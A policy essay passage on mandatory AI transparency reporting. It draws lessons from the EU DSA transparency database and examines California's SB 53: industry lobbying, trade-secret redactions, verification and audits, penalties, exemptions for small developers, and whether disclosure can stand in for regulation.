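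The first round of reports, from 19 platforms, contained facts that outsiders could hardly have estimated. For example, X had over 2,000 moderators whose main language was English but at most two each for Dutch, Italian, Polish and several other languages. The database also helps show who decides what people may post online. *Automated Transparency* (2024) found that platforms based more than 99.8% of the decisions on their own terms of service, so almost none rested directly on a country's laws.

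The data also contained many errors. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) compared the early records with the platforms' own reports and found widespread inconsistencies, with X the worst. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) points out that Facebook and Instagram said in their reports that they used fully automated moderation extensively, yet recorded no fully automated decisions in the database. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) still found errors, including duplicate records and records in which TikTok, Facebook, Snapchat and LinkedIn had supposedly moderated posts before anyone published them.

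Researchers found these errors because the law required platforms to report similar facts in two places and in a structured form. If companies had reported voluntarily and chosen their own figures, researchers would have had much less to compare. The DSA's record is therefore better than a list of these errors suggests. Its reports have helped researchers learn more about platforms, but they haven't necessarily improved how platforms behave, since a platform can accurately report that it has two Dutch-speaking moderators without ever hiring more.

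Financial reporting has a longer history but is a less direct guide. Bernard (2024) notes in *Constructing Transparency Reporting for AI Foundation Models* that governments introduced financial reporting regimes after scandals, when it was much clearer what companies needed to report. Lawmakers writing AI reporting rules today have to guess which figures will matter, which is a reason to start with a short form that is easy to amend.

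### The fight over SB 53

Industry groups heavily influenced California's law. Three advocacy groups (Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) sponsored the bill, and Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless the legislature amended it. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed the August draft and called it extremely prescriptive (BSA, 2025).

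The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes that followed in September 2025 and says they were meant to address the opposition's concerns.

| Provision | Earlier version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
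| Risk assessments for models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Incidents involving a loss of control | Death, injury or property damage | Death or injury |

The legislature also excluded models below the compute threshold. The August draft covered all of a large developer's general-purpose models and counted property damage, so the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face might well have been reportable under it.

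In August 2025 OpenAI, Meta and Google were preparing a campaign to block state regulation of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). When New York considered an AI law, Chamber of Progress and other groups urged legislators to regulate particular misuses of AI instead of the models (R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*). This could address some harms, but regulators would learn nothing about a model until someone had misused it.

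### Would the figures help competitors or attackers?

BSA warned that detailed safety protocols could become a roadmap for bad actors, and McCandlish also used the word "roadmap" to describe what competitors might learn from the causes of Anthropic's speedup. xAI has sued California over its training data law. According to Mondaq, the company alleges that forced disclosure of trade secrets violates the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation.

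The usual reply is that developers can publish totals instead of methods, delay the sensitive figures, and give the most sensitive ones only to a regulator. This answers most of the objection, since a rounded compute total wouldn't show a competitor how to train a better model or help anyone plan a cyberattack. But a figure published six months late is less useful to forecasters, and one that only officials see can't improve a public trend line.

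Publishing totals could also do harm, because a company that learns it has fallen behind might cut its safety testing to catch up. Delaying publication would help only a little, since competitors can already see and test each other's products. But a company that wrongly fears it is behind might feel less pressure to cut testing once it sees the true figures.

SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) objects to the duty to justify redactions and would prefer that developers not have to disclose such information at all. But a short justification takes little work, and without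 one readers can't tell whether a developer removed something to protect a legitimate secret or to avoid embarrassment.

In the United States, the First Amendment may also limit mandatory disclosure, because it restricts the government's power to compel speech. Bommasani and colleagues explain that the Supreme Court has used several standards, all of which require the government to show that the duty to disclose is suited to a sufficiently important goal. A requirement to publish a short list of numbers would probably be easier to defend than a requirement to write at length about a contested subject like catastrophic risk.

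### Would companies file empty reports?

The first filings under California's training data law suggest that mandatory reports might disclose little. The law requires a "high-level summary" covering 12 kinds of information but doesn't specify how detailed it must be. Mondaq reports that OpenAI and Anthropic addressed all 12 but that neither named any datasets. On copyright, OpenAI disclosed only that some of its data "may be protected by copyright" and some is in the public domain.

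SB 53 has a similar weakness, because it leaves the content of the safety framework largely to the developer. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. He takes this as proof that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real" if it has to. That reading is a little harsh, since a company may have good legal reasons to promise less in a document the state can enforce. Either way, readers can't assume that the enforceable document is the one that guides the company.

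Supporters of mandates answer that the law should specify the fields and how to count each figure. A company that has to report its total training compute to one significant figure, including RL, can't reply that it used "diverse" resources. Experience with the DSA supports this view. X had to report its number of moderators by language, and the figures were clear and unflattering. Platforms often left optional fields in the database blank, and *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) notes how little they used the ones that would have put their decisions in context.

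Fixed fields work for quantities but not for judgements, such as whether a model might deceive its users, because no counting rule can ensure that a company answers candidly. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game if they wanted to, and he thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game one too.

Fixed fields also go out of date. A form from 2022 might have had no line for RL, which used little compute then, so some official body needs the power to revise the form. California's legislature removed a similar power from SB 53. An earlier version let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered, but now the Department of Technology can only make recommendations.

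### Who would check the figures?

The errors in reporting under the DSA show what can happen when companies report on themselves, and AI developers would have more opportunity to distort their figures because outsiders can't see a training run. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes SB 53 for lacking a systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

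The penalties are also small. At the prices assumed earlier for Claude, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $160 million, so SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is about 0.6% of that. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set penalties of up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first offence, or $16 million in this example, and up to 30% for later ones. Those penalties were for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it, so they aren't a direct alternative to a fine for a false report, but they show how a penalty can grow with the developer's investment.

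Audits are the natural remedy, but BSA considers them premature. It argues that AI auditing has no agreed professional standards, companies have few ways to identify a competent auditor, and auditors would need access to trade secrets and perhaps customers' personal data. CCIA adds that the EU lets developers assess themselves, and says compulsory audits would raise costs without improving safety.

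BSA's objection is fair when an auditor has to decide whether a company followed a vaguely worded safety protocol, but it is much less convincing for the figures that trackers need. Checking a total of chip-hours against a company's logs is closer to ordinary accounting, and the auditor doesn't need to read customers' messages or know how the model works. Governments are also no longer waiting for the auditing profession to mature. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California is setting up a register of auditors.

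Companies that choose their own auditors may pick lenient ones. Anthropic's proposal for federal rules tries to prevent this, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Each covered developer would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. A rating and assignment system would limit which evaluators it could choose. Evaluators could also work inside the company, as Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to allow. thezvi calls this commitment excellent but reports that neither company has fully delivered the promised access, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

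Even a perfect audit can't stop a developer from making a figure look better in ways the rules allow. For example, if reports counted only the final training run, a developer could leave out an early stage of training by calling it an experiment. An auditor can confirm that the developer followed the rule, but someone else has to notice that the rule no longer measures what it was meant to.

### What about small developers?

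Reporting can be expensive. Bommasani and colleagues found that social media companies had to build internal systems to collect their figures and maintain those systems across many countries. The cost would be a greater burden for a start-up than for Google, so most proposals exempt smaller companies. SB 53 requires only a basic report from them on each covered model, and Anthropic's proposal would exempt them based on their revenue and spending.

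CCIA makes the opposite complaint, that size limits ignore small companies whose models could be just as dangerous. No single threshold can satisfy both concerns, but a law can require less of small developers without exempting them completely. Training compute, the date training ended and the release date would fit on one page, and the developer should already have all three. Several small teams voluntarily publish far more. Independent audits and regular company reports cost more, so a law could require them only from the largest developers.

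Differing state rules might burden a small company more than any one report. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, describes a Michigan bill that would cover any developer, regardless of compute, that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Reason Foundation warns that compliance will become much harder if five or ten more states write their own definitions, and it suggests that they all follow the same national and international standards. It also proposes judging SB 53 by whether the reports turn out to contain anything valuable, which is a sensible test.

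### Could reporting take the place of action?

Some critics think disclosure is too weak a response to the risks. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten governance principles and found only partial or vague alignment. ARI quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and repeated that call on the day Amodei published his latest proposals for legislation (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

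One worry is that a legislature that has passed a transparency law can claim to have dealt with the problem, and a company can point to its reports when someone proposes a stricter rule. Reports also take up staff time that a company could have used to reduce risks. Bommasani and colleagues describe both concerns about social media transparency reports, which critics have called a form of marketing.

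In his June 2026 essay for Anthropic, Amodei writes that transparency was meant to come first. He says nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law could have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real risks. Disclosure would supply the evidence for better-targeted rules. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to require testing and let the government block unsafe models, much as aviation regulators can ground a plane.

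This sequence is some evidence against the critics, because Anthropic supported a transparency law and still asked for more. But mandatory reports don't explain much of the change. Amodei's main example of a danger that changed minds is Claude Mythos Preview and its effect on cybersecurity, which people could see without a state filing. And other companies may be content to stop at disclosure.

The stricter proposals would also need reported figures. Amodei's November plan includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a powerful new model to build its successor. A regulator couldn't enforce that rule without knowing when the developer finished training the model and when staff first used it for research.
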